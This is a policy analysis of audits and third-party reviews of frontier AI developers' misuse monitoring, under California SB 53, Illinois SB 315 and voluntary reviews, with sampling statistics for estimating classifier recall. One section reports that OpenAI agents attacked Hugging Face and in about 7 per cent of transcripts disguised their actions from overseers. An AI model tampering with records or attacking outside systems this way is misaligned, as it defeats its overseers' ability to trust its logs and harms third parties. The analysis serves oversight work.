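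Anthropic supported the version without audits. The experts' phrase "trust but verify" had become a slogan for the bill. The committee took it to mean that outsiders should check developers' claims, while Anthropic wrote that SB 53 implemented the principle "through disclosure requirements". Disclosure alone would not have revealed Northmoor's nine-day gap.

SB 53 still requires developers to disclose some information about outside checks. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of mitigations, and its report on each new model must cover third parties' involvement. The bill's July text would also have required developers to disclose whether those third parties were independent, how much access they had before release and what restrictions they worked under. Under the final law, a developer could comply by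 reporting that no outsider had examined its monitoring.

The legislature may reconsider whether to require audits. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), the California Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53 every year, based partly on international standards.

### Who may carry out an Illinois audit?

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act closely follows SB 53 but adds annual audits. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill and that the Illinois House passed it unanimously. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work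 as intended.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the audit's result.

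The Act doesn't define "financial interest". An auditor that owned shares in Northmoor would clearly have one. It's less clear whether the ban covers a firm that earns $500,000 from the audit and $5 million a year from other work for Northmoor. Such a firm would have a strong reason not to upset Northmoor. The audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it, but this requirement may not cover their employer's other contracts.

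Auditors have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". TechNet, an industry group that had also sought changes to SB 53, told legislators that AI safety has no established national standards or certifications, so auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". This is a fair criticism of an audit of version A, but an audit of version B would be much less subjective.

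### Does the Illinois audit cover misuse monitoring?

The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires a developer to publish a framework, follow it and make no materially false or misleading statements about doing so. Like California's law, Section 10 doesn't list misuse monitoring among the framework's topics.

Whether an auditor looks at monitoring therefore depends mostly on what the developer has promised. The auditor would have plenty to check in Northmoor's records under version B but very little under version A. California's abandoned clause would have required auditors to report promises too unclear to assess, a rule Illinois also left out.

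Even with version B, the auditor would have some discretion. The auditor has to report whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe any "material deviations". The nine days without screening are 10 per cent of a quarter but only 2.5 per cent of a year, so an auditor might conclude that Northmoor had substantially complied. The auditor would find it harder to leave out the gap as immaterial, because nobody screened any API traffic on those days.

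The Act does not require the auditor to measure recall, so a developer that missed most misuse could still get a good report. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework, and have an evaluator confirm it, and its product could still be risky.

The "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls may be the most useful part of the audit for misuse monitoring. An auditor could ask how Northmoor would know if its classifiers stopped receiving traffic. If nobody would notice, the auditor could say so in the report, even if the framework had never promised an alarm.

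The audit mostly does not cover incident reporting, because that duty is in Section 15. Section 15 gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If an auditor found an incident that Northmoor had identified but not reported, the Act would not clearly require the auditor to mention it, unless Northmoor's framework also promised to report incidents.

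### Who sees the Illinois report?

The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions make sense for customers' conversations, but an auditor who can't keep copies may struggle to defend a finding the developer later disputes.

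Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It also sends the redacted copy to the Illinois Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It can redact information on much the same grounds as in California, which would probably cover most details of how its classifiers work.

It is unclear whether the Attorney General can see the whole report. He may ask for access, but the Act allows the same redactions when he does. Another provision exempts unredacted reports in his possession from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected him to have some. The developer must keep the full version until five years after the model's deployment ends, so it should still exist if an investigator demands it.

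The published copy could also help California enforce SB 53. Northmoor would probably use the same framework in both states, since the two laws require nearly the same contents. If its Illinois auditor reported the nine-day gap, California's Attorney General could read about it on Northmoor's website and would have a good start on a case.

### What if a developer skips the audit?

The engrossed text of the Illinois bill, which predates the signed law, makes failure to have an audit a violation. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can sue. Dougherty gives the same maximums for the signed law.

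If an audit cost $2 million, a developer could in theory save money by skipping the first one. But a missing report is much easier to notice than a gap in monitoring. The developer would also have failed to publish a required document, and customers and journalists would suspect it of hiding something.

A critical audit report carries no penalty by itself. The Attorney General would still have to prove in court that the developer had violated its framework or another part of the Act. The engrossed text also has no penalty for auditors, so an auditor who knowingly hid a problem could face action only under another law.

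Illinois developers must start following their frameworks on 1 January 2028, the same day the audit requirement begins. An auditor who started work that month would have almost no record to examine, so the first report on a full year of monitoring is unlikely before 2029. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after 1 January 2028 has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

### California's new rules for auditors

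Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing in September 2026 (MLex, *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits*, 2026). Neither appears to require an audit.

SB 813 creates a voluntary system for outside assessments of AI systems and models. From January 2027, "independent verification organizations" will carry out these assessments under the direction of the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The organisations must have appropriate expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. The agency will also set up working groups to help identify safety standards.

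According to CIO Dive, these organisations will be able to assess compliance with state law, which could include SB 53. Northmoor could hire one to check whether it had followed its framework. But the system is voluntary, and companies with good monitoring have the most reason to use it. If Northmoor's managers knew about the nine-day gap, they might prefer not to hire an organisation that would record it.

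AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. An early draft defined a "covered audit" as one that another state statute requires. If the signed version kept that definition, the registry's rules for covered audits would not apply to a voluntary review of a developer's framework, but they would apply to audits under SB 53 if the legislature later required them.

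The two laws respond to the 2025 objections because they should help produce qualified auditors and common standards. California is trying to build the profession before it requires anyone to hire an auditor, while Illinois set a date for required audits and is relying on the market to supply enough auditors by then.

### New York and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature had passed by July 2025 required independent audits of compliance and set much larger penalties than SB 53, up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for a repeat.

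Accounts of New York's final RAISE Act differ. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine states that it does not require independent audits, whereas Dougherty reports that it requires a single audit when a developer becomes large enough to be covered. The law firm is probably right, since it was comparing the three statutes, and Cooley also treats independent verification as something that Illinois introduced. Private parties can't make up for a lack of audits by suing, because the act expressly rules this out, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

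The White House accord of September 2026 provides for an external auditor, but it is voluntary, so a company that signed it could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law. A company that falsely claimed to have passed such an audit might still be liable under SB 53 if the claim concerned how it manages catastrophic risk.

In the table, dashes mark measures that don't make an audit compulsory.

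| Measure | Audit required? | Scope | Auditor's independence | Who sees the result | Maximum penalty for skipping it | Start of audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Yes, every year | Compliance with the developer's protocol, and unclear promises | Must be independent | Attorney General gets a summary | $10,000 to $10 million, depending on severity | 2030 |
| SB 53 as signed | No | – | – | – | – | – |
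| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not | – | – | – | – | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | Section 10, including compliance with the developer's framework | No financial interest either way, and no fee tied to the result | Public gets a summary and a redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million | 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | – | Standards for assessors and auditors | – | – | – |
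| White House accord | No, voluntary | – | External auditor | – | – | – |

### Could federal rules replace the Illinois audit?

Illinois lets developers follow federal rules instead of its own if the state's emergency management agency has designated those rules. The agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document only if the document requires independent audits substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, or stricter. A voluntary accord requires nothing, so it shouldn't qualify. A developer that chooses designated federal rules and then breaks them also violates the Illinois Act.

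This option could weaken checks on misuse monitoring. The federal audits would have to cover the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and its reporting of critical safety incidents, but this part of the Act doesn't mention compliance with the developer's own framework. If Northmoor switched to such federal rules, an auditor might never check its promise to screen all traffic.

Congress could also override the state laws completely. In July 2026, Pritzker complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, and McNerney made a similar complaint in September. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the state laws but would have preferred federal rules. If Congress replaced the state laws with a federal law that didn't require audits, the Illinois requirement could disappear before any auditor had reported on a full year of monitoring.

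## What would a third-party review of monitoring involve?

Illinois won't require audits until 2028, so for now developers mostly decide whether outsiders may check their monitoring. Several work with outside evaluators, but mainly to test their models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as "evaluations conducted on frontier models". Such tests don't show whether Northmoor's analysts notice when a customer asks for attack code.

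Finding out whether a developer monitors its models as it promised requires a compliance review. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether a framework is good enough to manage the risk. If Northmoor promises to review every flag within 24 hours, a compliance reviewer checks whether it did so, while an adequacy reviewer judges whether 24 hours is soon enough. That seems doubtful when an attacker can finish in six hours.

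### What evaluators get under the Code of Practice

As Samwald and colleagues set out, Measure 3.5 of the EU's Code requires a signatory to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model itself, in both its most capable version on the market and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators also get both versions' chains of thought, where these exist. A signatory is exempt only if the model is no riskier than an accepted reference model.

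The Code also bars signatories from taking "legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find, as long as the evaluators don't deliberately disrupt the service, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. Signatories normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, and they can't train their models on the evaluators' questions without permission.

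None of these rights covers conversation logs, flags or analysts' decisions. If an evaluator spent a month asking the public model for attack code and nobody suspended her account, that would be weak evidence of how Northmoor treats customers, because the company knows who she is and might regard a suspension as retaliation.

Under the Code, a company assesses each year whether it has followed its framework, and it doesn't have to involve an outsider. If Northmoor's staff never noticed the nine-day gap, the assessment wouldn't mention it.

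### Checking one promise

Homewood and colleagues examine the choices a developer would face when commissioning a compliance review. Suppose Northmoor's framework also contains this promise: "An analyst reviews every flagged biological-weapons query within 24 hours." In one year, the classifier flags 2,000 such queries. Analysts review 1,940 on time and 60 late, mostly at weekends.

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence a reviewer could use into four kinds. The table applies them to Northmoor's promise.

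| Evidence | What the reviewer reads | Whom she interviews | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Framework, organisation chart, board minutes, signed statements from managers | Senior executives | Someone is responsible for keeping the promise |
| Procedural | Analysts' written instructions, internal reports, approval emails | The manager of the review queue | Northmoor has a process that would keep the promise if staff followed it |
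| Operational | Analysts' messages and escalations, notes from watching them work | Analysts, including those who work weekends | How staff follow the process in practice |
| Technical | System logs, with the times when each flag arrived and an analyst closed it | Engineers who can explain gaps in the logs | How many flags Northmoor reviewed on time |

A reviewer who saw only the organisation chart and the board minutes would probably conclude that Northmoor takes the promise seriously. A weekend analyst might tell her about the late reviews, but she would need the logs to count them and report that Northmoor met its time limit for 97 per cent of flags.

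She then has to decide whether 97 per cent is enough. The simplest approach is to grade Northmoor against the promise as written. Northmoor promised to review "every" flag, so it would fail on a pass/fail scale, or count as "partially compliant" on a more lenient one. This takes little work and is easy for outsiders to understand, but it doesn't help Northmoor find out what went wrong.

Alternatively, Northmoor could turn the promise into controls before the review. These are specific measures that a reviewer can check one by one, such as:

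- the queue automatically records when each flag arrives and when an analyst closes it
- at least two trained analysts are on duty every day
- a manager gets an alert when a flag has waited 18 hours
- an engineer gets an alert when the classifier stops receiving traffic

The reviewer might find that only one analyst works on Sundays, which would explain most of the delays. The alert for engineers would also have revealed the nine-day gap within hours. Finance and technology companies commonly use controls in this way. Writing controls costs money, and rigid ones can make it harder to respond when misuse changes.

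Homewood and colleagues also describe grading each process by its maturity, from improvised to "optimized". They think this probably goes further than a compliance review needs, because the company must define several levels of performance instead of only the one that counts as compliance.

Whichever method she used, the reviewer would find the promise ambiguous. The 24 hours could start when the customer sends the query or when the classifier flags it, which might be much later if the classifier works through stored traffic overnight. It is also unclear what counts as a review. An analyst who closed 300 flags in ten minutes would have spent two seconds on each, but the logs would show that he reviewed them all on time. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers point out commitments that need a clearer definition, and the abandoned audit clause in SB 53 would have required auditors to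 do so.

### Who could review a developer's monitoring?

No type of firm has all the skills a review needs. Homewood and colleagues rate the four biggest accounting firms highly for their experience with compliance and sensitive information, but low for their knowledge of AI. Firms that evaluate AI models understand the models but had no experience of compliance reviews when the paper appeared in May 2025.

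Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two. For Northmoor's promise, accountants could check the times in the logs. Someone with training in biology would have to judge whether an analyst was right to dismiss a question about growing bacteria, but neither kind of firm necessarily employs one.

Security firms and law firms are also candidates. Security firms are used to handling secret information, but one of the paper's examples, Mandiant, belongs to Google and could hardly review Google or its competitors. Lawyers are good at interviewing staff and gathering evidence, and their communications with a client may be legally privileged. Homewood and colleagues count privilege as an advantage for the company, but it is a drawback for a regulator because the company might use it to withhold the findings.

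### How much confidence should a review give?

Two reviewers could both report that Northmoor kept its promise, one after reading a policy document and the other after checking a year of logs. Readers need to know what evidence a reviewer examined to judge how far to trust the conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels for outside assessments of AI companies. It argues that assessors should look at the whole organisation, provide continuous assurance and have "deep, secure, and timely access" to information.

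Accountants already distinguish between two levels of assurance. Limited assurance means only that they found nothing to suggest a claim was wrong, while reasonable assurance means they gathered enough evidence to say it was right. A reviewer could give limited assurance that Northmoor's analysts met the 24-hour limit after interviewing managers and reading their procedures, but she would have to test the records to give reasonable assurance. Her evidence would be even stronger if Northmoor's systems sent her the daily counts throughout the year, because she would no longer depend on the company's staff to extract them.

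Homewood and colleagues group their options into three packages. Under the "minimalist" package, an accounting firm looks only at structural evidence, and the company announces that a review took place. This would almost certainly miss Northmoor's 60 late reviews. Under the "more ambitious" package, an evaluation firm joins the accountants, and they read procedures and interview staff every year, so they might hear about the weekends. Under the "comprehensive" package, reviewers also see technical evidence. The company publishes a summary report and delays certain steps, such as releasing a model, until it has fixed problems in key areas.

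According to the paper, the first two packages are feasible for leading developers. That is probably true, but the minimalist review would be of little use for misuse monitoring, because most failures occur in daily operations.

Regulators may still be able to obtain a review that a company decides not to publish. The AI Office could ask for the report under Article 91, and California's Attorney General could try to get it with a subpoena. This helps enforcement but may discourage companies from commissioning reviews. Homewood and colleagues warn that a court could find a company negligent if it learns of a danger from a review and does nothing.

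According to the same paper, at least two companies had promised compliance reviews by May 2025: G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and Anthropic, whose framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. These promises were voluntary, but California can penalize a large developer covered by SB 53 for skipping a review promised in its framework, at least until the developer removes the promise. How much a regulator could learn from such a review would depend on whether the reviewer saw the developer's logs or only its policies.

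### What METR's investigation showed about evidence

Outside researchers have already worked from a developer's internal records, though not to review its monitoring of customers. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they saw during their six days there. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to a shared message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

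OpenAI chose which dates the researchers investigated. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation of the incident and its plans to prevent another. The researchers could therefore establish a lot about what the agents did, but their task was not to determine whether OpenAI had followed its framework.

The researchers' experience is still useful to anyone planning a compliance review. The original plan was for only two days on site. In their first report to OpenAI, they asked how the company had assembled the data, and it invited them back. In a second report, they noted that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them again and supplied a fuller set of transcripts, though a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing. A reviewer at Northmoor should likewise ask how staff produced the records they give her. If they export only flagged conversations, the records will leave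 out the unscreened API traffic.

Return visits also let the researchers correct a misunderstanding. They had thought "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the agents' messages, meant a stage of a project. On their third visit they learned it was an agent's name. A reviewer who has one afternoon with a company's records could easily misread an abbreviation in an analyst's notes in a similar way.

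The volume of material was a bigger problem, because it forced Wijk and colleagues to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Checking the times of 2,000 flags is far easier than interpreting 1,300 very long transcripts, but a reviewer searching Northmoor's full traffic for misuse would also need AI tools and would have to check their work.

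In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, for instance by making it look as though they had run a different command. All the tampering that the researchers found was small in scale. Tampering is probably a smaller risk with ordinary customer conversations, which the developer's servers record, but a reviewer should be wary of any log that an AI agent can edit.

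METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the researchers used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could redact non-public information. It limited the public report to 30 unedited excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100. The researchers say OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

METR has since called for wider access in investigations of this kind. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For customer misuse, the equivalent would be access to the complete logs and to the analysts who worked on them.

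### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the evaluators would have "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This access would be valuable for checking misuse monitoring. For example, an evaluator at Northmoor might find the message in which an engineer told a colleague that API traffic was bypassing the classifiers.

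Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In October, Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report their findings, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

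Both companies objected to this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own conclusions and publications, though it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't ask to approve the full text.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it.
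- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks.
- Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, examining the quality of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The summary of OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "monitoring systems" among the subjects, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors may get access to them. However, the initial assessments concern models during training and internal use, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, so they would not check how OpenAI watches its customers. The post also notes that none of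 the four firms will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, as a compliance review would. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of monitors, but not yet on its scope, which could include misuse by customers.

The assessors' access is also not comparable to "employee-like" access, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

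Employees may still be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). SB 53's whistleblower protection doesn't cover reports made to an outside evaluator. Homewood and colleagues recommend that companies allow anonymous interviews and explain exactly what confidentiality agreements permit.

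Some of the pilot's terms would be worth copying in a review of misuse monitoring. Transluce will publish what access it requested and which requests OpenAI refused. It will also send its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Northmoor refused to show a reviewer its API logs and she published the refusal, the AI Office would know what to request under Article 91.

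### Can a reviewer be independent of the company that lets her in?

Critics object that the developer usually chooses the reviewer and often pays for the review. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture could therefore lose much more than its review fee if it fell out with Anthropic. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

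A company can reduce the reviewer's conflict of interest by choosing one that sells it nothing else. The reviewer's size also matters. A specialist firm that earns $2 million a year from each of four developers risks a quarter of that income if it annoys one of them. A large accounting firm could afford to lose the client and has a reputation to protect, but the partner in charge of the account might still want to keep it.

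METR and Transluce avoid the problem of fees by refusing payment for their assessments, but they still depend on developers for access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about making developers less willing to invite outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this worry, but other reviewers presumably feel the same pressure.

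A regulator could remove most of this dependence by choosing the reviewer and billing the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* also discusses alternatives to having the audited company pay. The European Commission can already appoint experts to evaluate a model, but those experts might not get to see the review queue. In the United States, a state would probably need a new law to let its regulator choose the reviewer and bill the developer.

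### Customers' privacy and the developer's secrets

A reviewer who reads flagged conversations sees messages that customers thought were private, and most of those customers have done nothing wrong. But she can find the 60 late reviews from the log timestamps alone. She needs to read conversations only to judge whether analysts made the right decisions, and a sample would be enough for that.

Northmoor could remove names from the sample and show it to her in a supervised room where she can't make copies. Homewood and colleagues recommend precautions like these and a record of every file a reviewer opens. Removing names won't always hide who someone is, since a question about a laboratory accident may identify the laboratory. That risk seems acceptable for a few hundred conversations but not for all of Northmoor's traffic.

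Developers also worry that reviewers will reveal how their classifiers work. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security failures caused by outsiders at public companies between 2000 and 2020. But a reviewer checking the 24-hour limit doesn't need to know which words trigger a flag. The company could withhold the classifier's thresholds, or let her read them on site if she also had to judge whether they were sensible.

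Some precautions would make the review worse. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having their staff watch embedded evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. Analysts are less likely to admit gaps in monitoring, such as a queue that nobody checks on Sundays, if someone from the legal department is listening. Exclusive contracts would protect trade secrets, but few people are qualified to do this work, and each contract would leave fewer of them available to other developers.

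### Missing standards and false assurance

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a field without uniform rules, in which even the evaluators consider their methods far from sufficient. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it's very difficult to make sure test results apply much beyond the settings in which researchers tested the model. This is a serious problem for predicting how a model will behave, but it matters less for checking whether an analyst closed a flag within 24 hours, which mainly requires accurate timestamps and a complete list of flags.

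Reviewers need common rules about their working conditions, and some now exist. Transluce will describe the terms of its OpenAI pilot using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. If every reviewer did this, readers could tell whether the reviewer behind a favourable report had seen the logs or only a slide presentation.

Homewood and colleagues warn that a reviewer may also declare a company compliant when it isn't, perhaps because she wants to keep the client or because the company withheld records. A second reviewer with different expertise might notice what the first missed.

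An accurate report can still mislead people. If Northmoor advertised its monitoring as "independently reviewed", customers and politicians might reasonably assume that it catches most misuse, even though the reviewer checked only how quickly analysts reviewed flags. The reviewer can make this misunderstanding less likely by stating on the first page that she checked nothing else.

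## Which tests can show that monitoring works?

Suppose Northmoor gives a reviewer access to its records, systems and staff. She wants to know whether its monitoring exists, whether it operated throughout the quarter and whether it catches misuse. The easiest tests show only whether the monitoring exists.

PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 5*, written for financial auditors checking American companies' internal controls, ranks four kinds of test from least to most evidence: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and independently carrying out the control again. Under the standard, asking staff is not enough on its own to conclude that a control is effective. The tests in the table follow a similar order.

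| Test | What the reviewer does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading policies | Reads written procedures and interviews managers | Existence |
| Tracing past cases | Follows individual cases from alert to action | Existence, and operation in those cases |
| Sampling logs | Checks random flags and random unflagged conversations | Operation, and effectiveness if the sample is large enough |
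| Replaying known misuse | Runs old cases through the current classifiers | Effectiveness of the classifiers against familiar misuse |
| Seeded tests | Plants authorised examples of misuse and records what happens | Operation and effectiveness, for the kinds of misuse she plants |

### Reading policies and tracing cases

The reviewer can learn from Northmoor's policies what the company intends to do, but not whether anyone does it. She can also judge whether the system would work if staff ran it exactly as written. She would learn from the documents that the classifier scores each conversation separately, and could predict that it would miss people who split a task over several accounts, but not how many people do this.

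Next, she can follow past cases through the system, which auditors call a walkthrough. For each case, she would look at the stored conversation, the classifier's score, the time of the flag, the analyst's notes and the time of the suspension, and question the people who handled it.

Her results depend on which records she samples. If she picks 20 suspended accounts, she will see only cases where monitoring worked. If she picks 20 flags, she may find some that waited for days. If she picks raw requests, she can find traffic that never reached a classifier. With 20 API requests from randomly chosen days, she would have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one from the nine days when the classifiers missed all API traffic.

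The reviewer also needs to know what the analyst read before signing off and why he reached his decision. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an organisation for American auditors, advises that checking for a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a control is effective.

### Sampling flags and conversations

A few dozen traced cases may not be typical, so the reviewer should also draw a random sample. A modest sample is enough to check operation. If she checks 300 of Northmoor's 30,000 flags and finds that analysts reviewed every one within 24 hours, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of all flags were reviewed late. If 1 per cent had been late, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would have been only about 5 per cent (0.99 to the power of 300).

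To check whether monitoring works, a reviewer has to look for misuse among conversations that nobody flagged, and misuse is rare. If a share *p* of conversations is misuse, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains any is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For example, if one conversation in 100,000 is misuse, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing any. A reviewer who read all 10,000 and found nothing would have learned very little, because she would usually find nothing whether or not the monitoring worked.

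She would need to read about 300,000 conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. At Northmoor, where the true rate is one in 300,000, she would need to read about 900,000, which would take more than seven years of full-time work at one a minute. She could have an AI model read them first, but then she would need to know how much misuse it missed.

### Estimating recall

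The reviewer can combine the two kinds of sample to estimate recall, the share of all misuse that the system catches. Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 of a million conversations, and analysts confirm that 500 are misuse. The reviewer then checks 3,000 of the 990,000 unflagged conversations and finds no misuse.

Even when a random sample of *n* contains no misuse, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. Here that is 3 in 3,000, or 0.1 per cent. Since 0.1 per cent of 990,000 is 990, the classifier could have missed up to about 990 cases. Its recall could then be as low as 500 out of 1,490, or 34 per cent.

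If the reviewer had found a single case among the 3,000, her best estimate would be 330 missed cases and a recall of 60 per cent, but recall could be as low as 24 per cent. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) warns that such estimates are least reliable when the unsearched pool is large and few items in it are relevant. Both are true of misuse monitoring. To show that recall was at least 90 per cent, she would have to check more than 50,000 unflagged conversations and find no misuse. At one a minute, this would take about five months of full-time work.

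Lawyers face a similar problem when they search millions of documents for the relevant ones before a trial. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), they became oddly fixated on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate the share of relevant documents in the unreviewed pile to within 2 percentage points. That may be precise enough for some lawsuits, but across 990,000 conversations, an error of 2 percentage points is 19,800 conversations, about 40 times the number of cases the analysts confirmed.

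A reviewer could find missed cases faster by checking conversations that scored just below the classifier's threshold. This would help Northmoor improve the classifier, but the reviewer would not see misuse that scored much lower.

The calculation also assumes that the analysts judged the flags correctly. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021), a critique of legal search methods, points out that losses at each stage compound. If keyword searches find 70 per cent of the relevant documents, software keeps 80 per cent of those and human reviewers recognise 75 per cent of what remains, the whole process finds only 42 per cent.

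If a developer's classifiers scan 95 per cent of misuse, flag 80 per cent of the misuse they scan, and analysts recognise 75 per cent of the misuse flagged, the system catches 57 per cent of all misuse. The developer could truthfully advertise the 80 per cent figure, so a reviewer should ask for the recall of the whole system. She should also check a sample of the flags that analysts dismissed. If analysts dismissed 9,500 flags and she found three real cases in a sample of 300, that would suggest they had dismissed about 95 real cases in total.

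The assessor should judge the conversations without knowing what the analysts decided. Grossman and Cormack warn that if assessors know or can guess the earlier decision, the estimate could be wrong by any amount. Northmoor could mix confirmed, dismissed and unflagged conversations and hide the labels from her.

Even then, experts disagree. In legal searches, if one expert reads every document and a second grades her work, the first will have found only about 65 per cent of the documents that the second considers relevant. A majority vote of three experts might raise this to about 75 per cent. Some of the misuse that Northmoor appears to miss may therefore be borderline.

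### What published measurements cover

Anthropic has published figures for classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that flagged 0.05 per cent of the company's production traffic, compared with 0.38 per cent for the previous generation. At Northmoor's volume, the newer system would produce 150,000 flags a quarter and the older one 1.14 million.

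A lower flag rate saves work and inconveniences fewer legitimate users, but it doesn't measure recall, the share of misuse that the classifier catches. A classifier that never flagged anything would have a flag rate of zero but catch no misuse. To test what the system missed, the researchers had people try to break it. In more than 1,700 hours, nobody found a way to make it answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

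Cunningham and colleagues also compared earlier designs. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older system and two in 226,000 queries to a newer one, a rate about half as high. But if the newer system had been no better than the old one, testers would still have had about a one in five chance of finding two weaknesses or fewer. The researchers have other evidence of improvement, but this comparison shows that small counts can be weak evidence even after hundreds of thousands of queries.

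These tests measure how hard it is for a determined person to get past the blocking. They don't show what share of customers' misuse the classifiers catch, or whether anyone acts on the flags.

An average can also hide large differences between groups of users. The classifiers in the earlier paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of one set of chemistry questions but 26 per cent of a harder set. A reviewer who saw only the average for all traffic might not realise how often the system flagged professional chemists.

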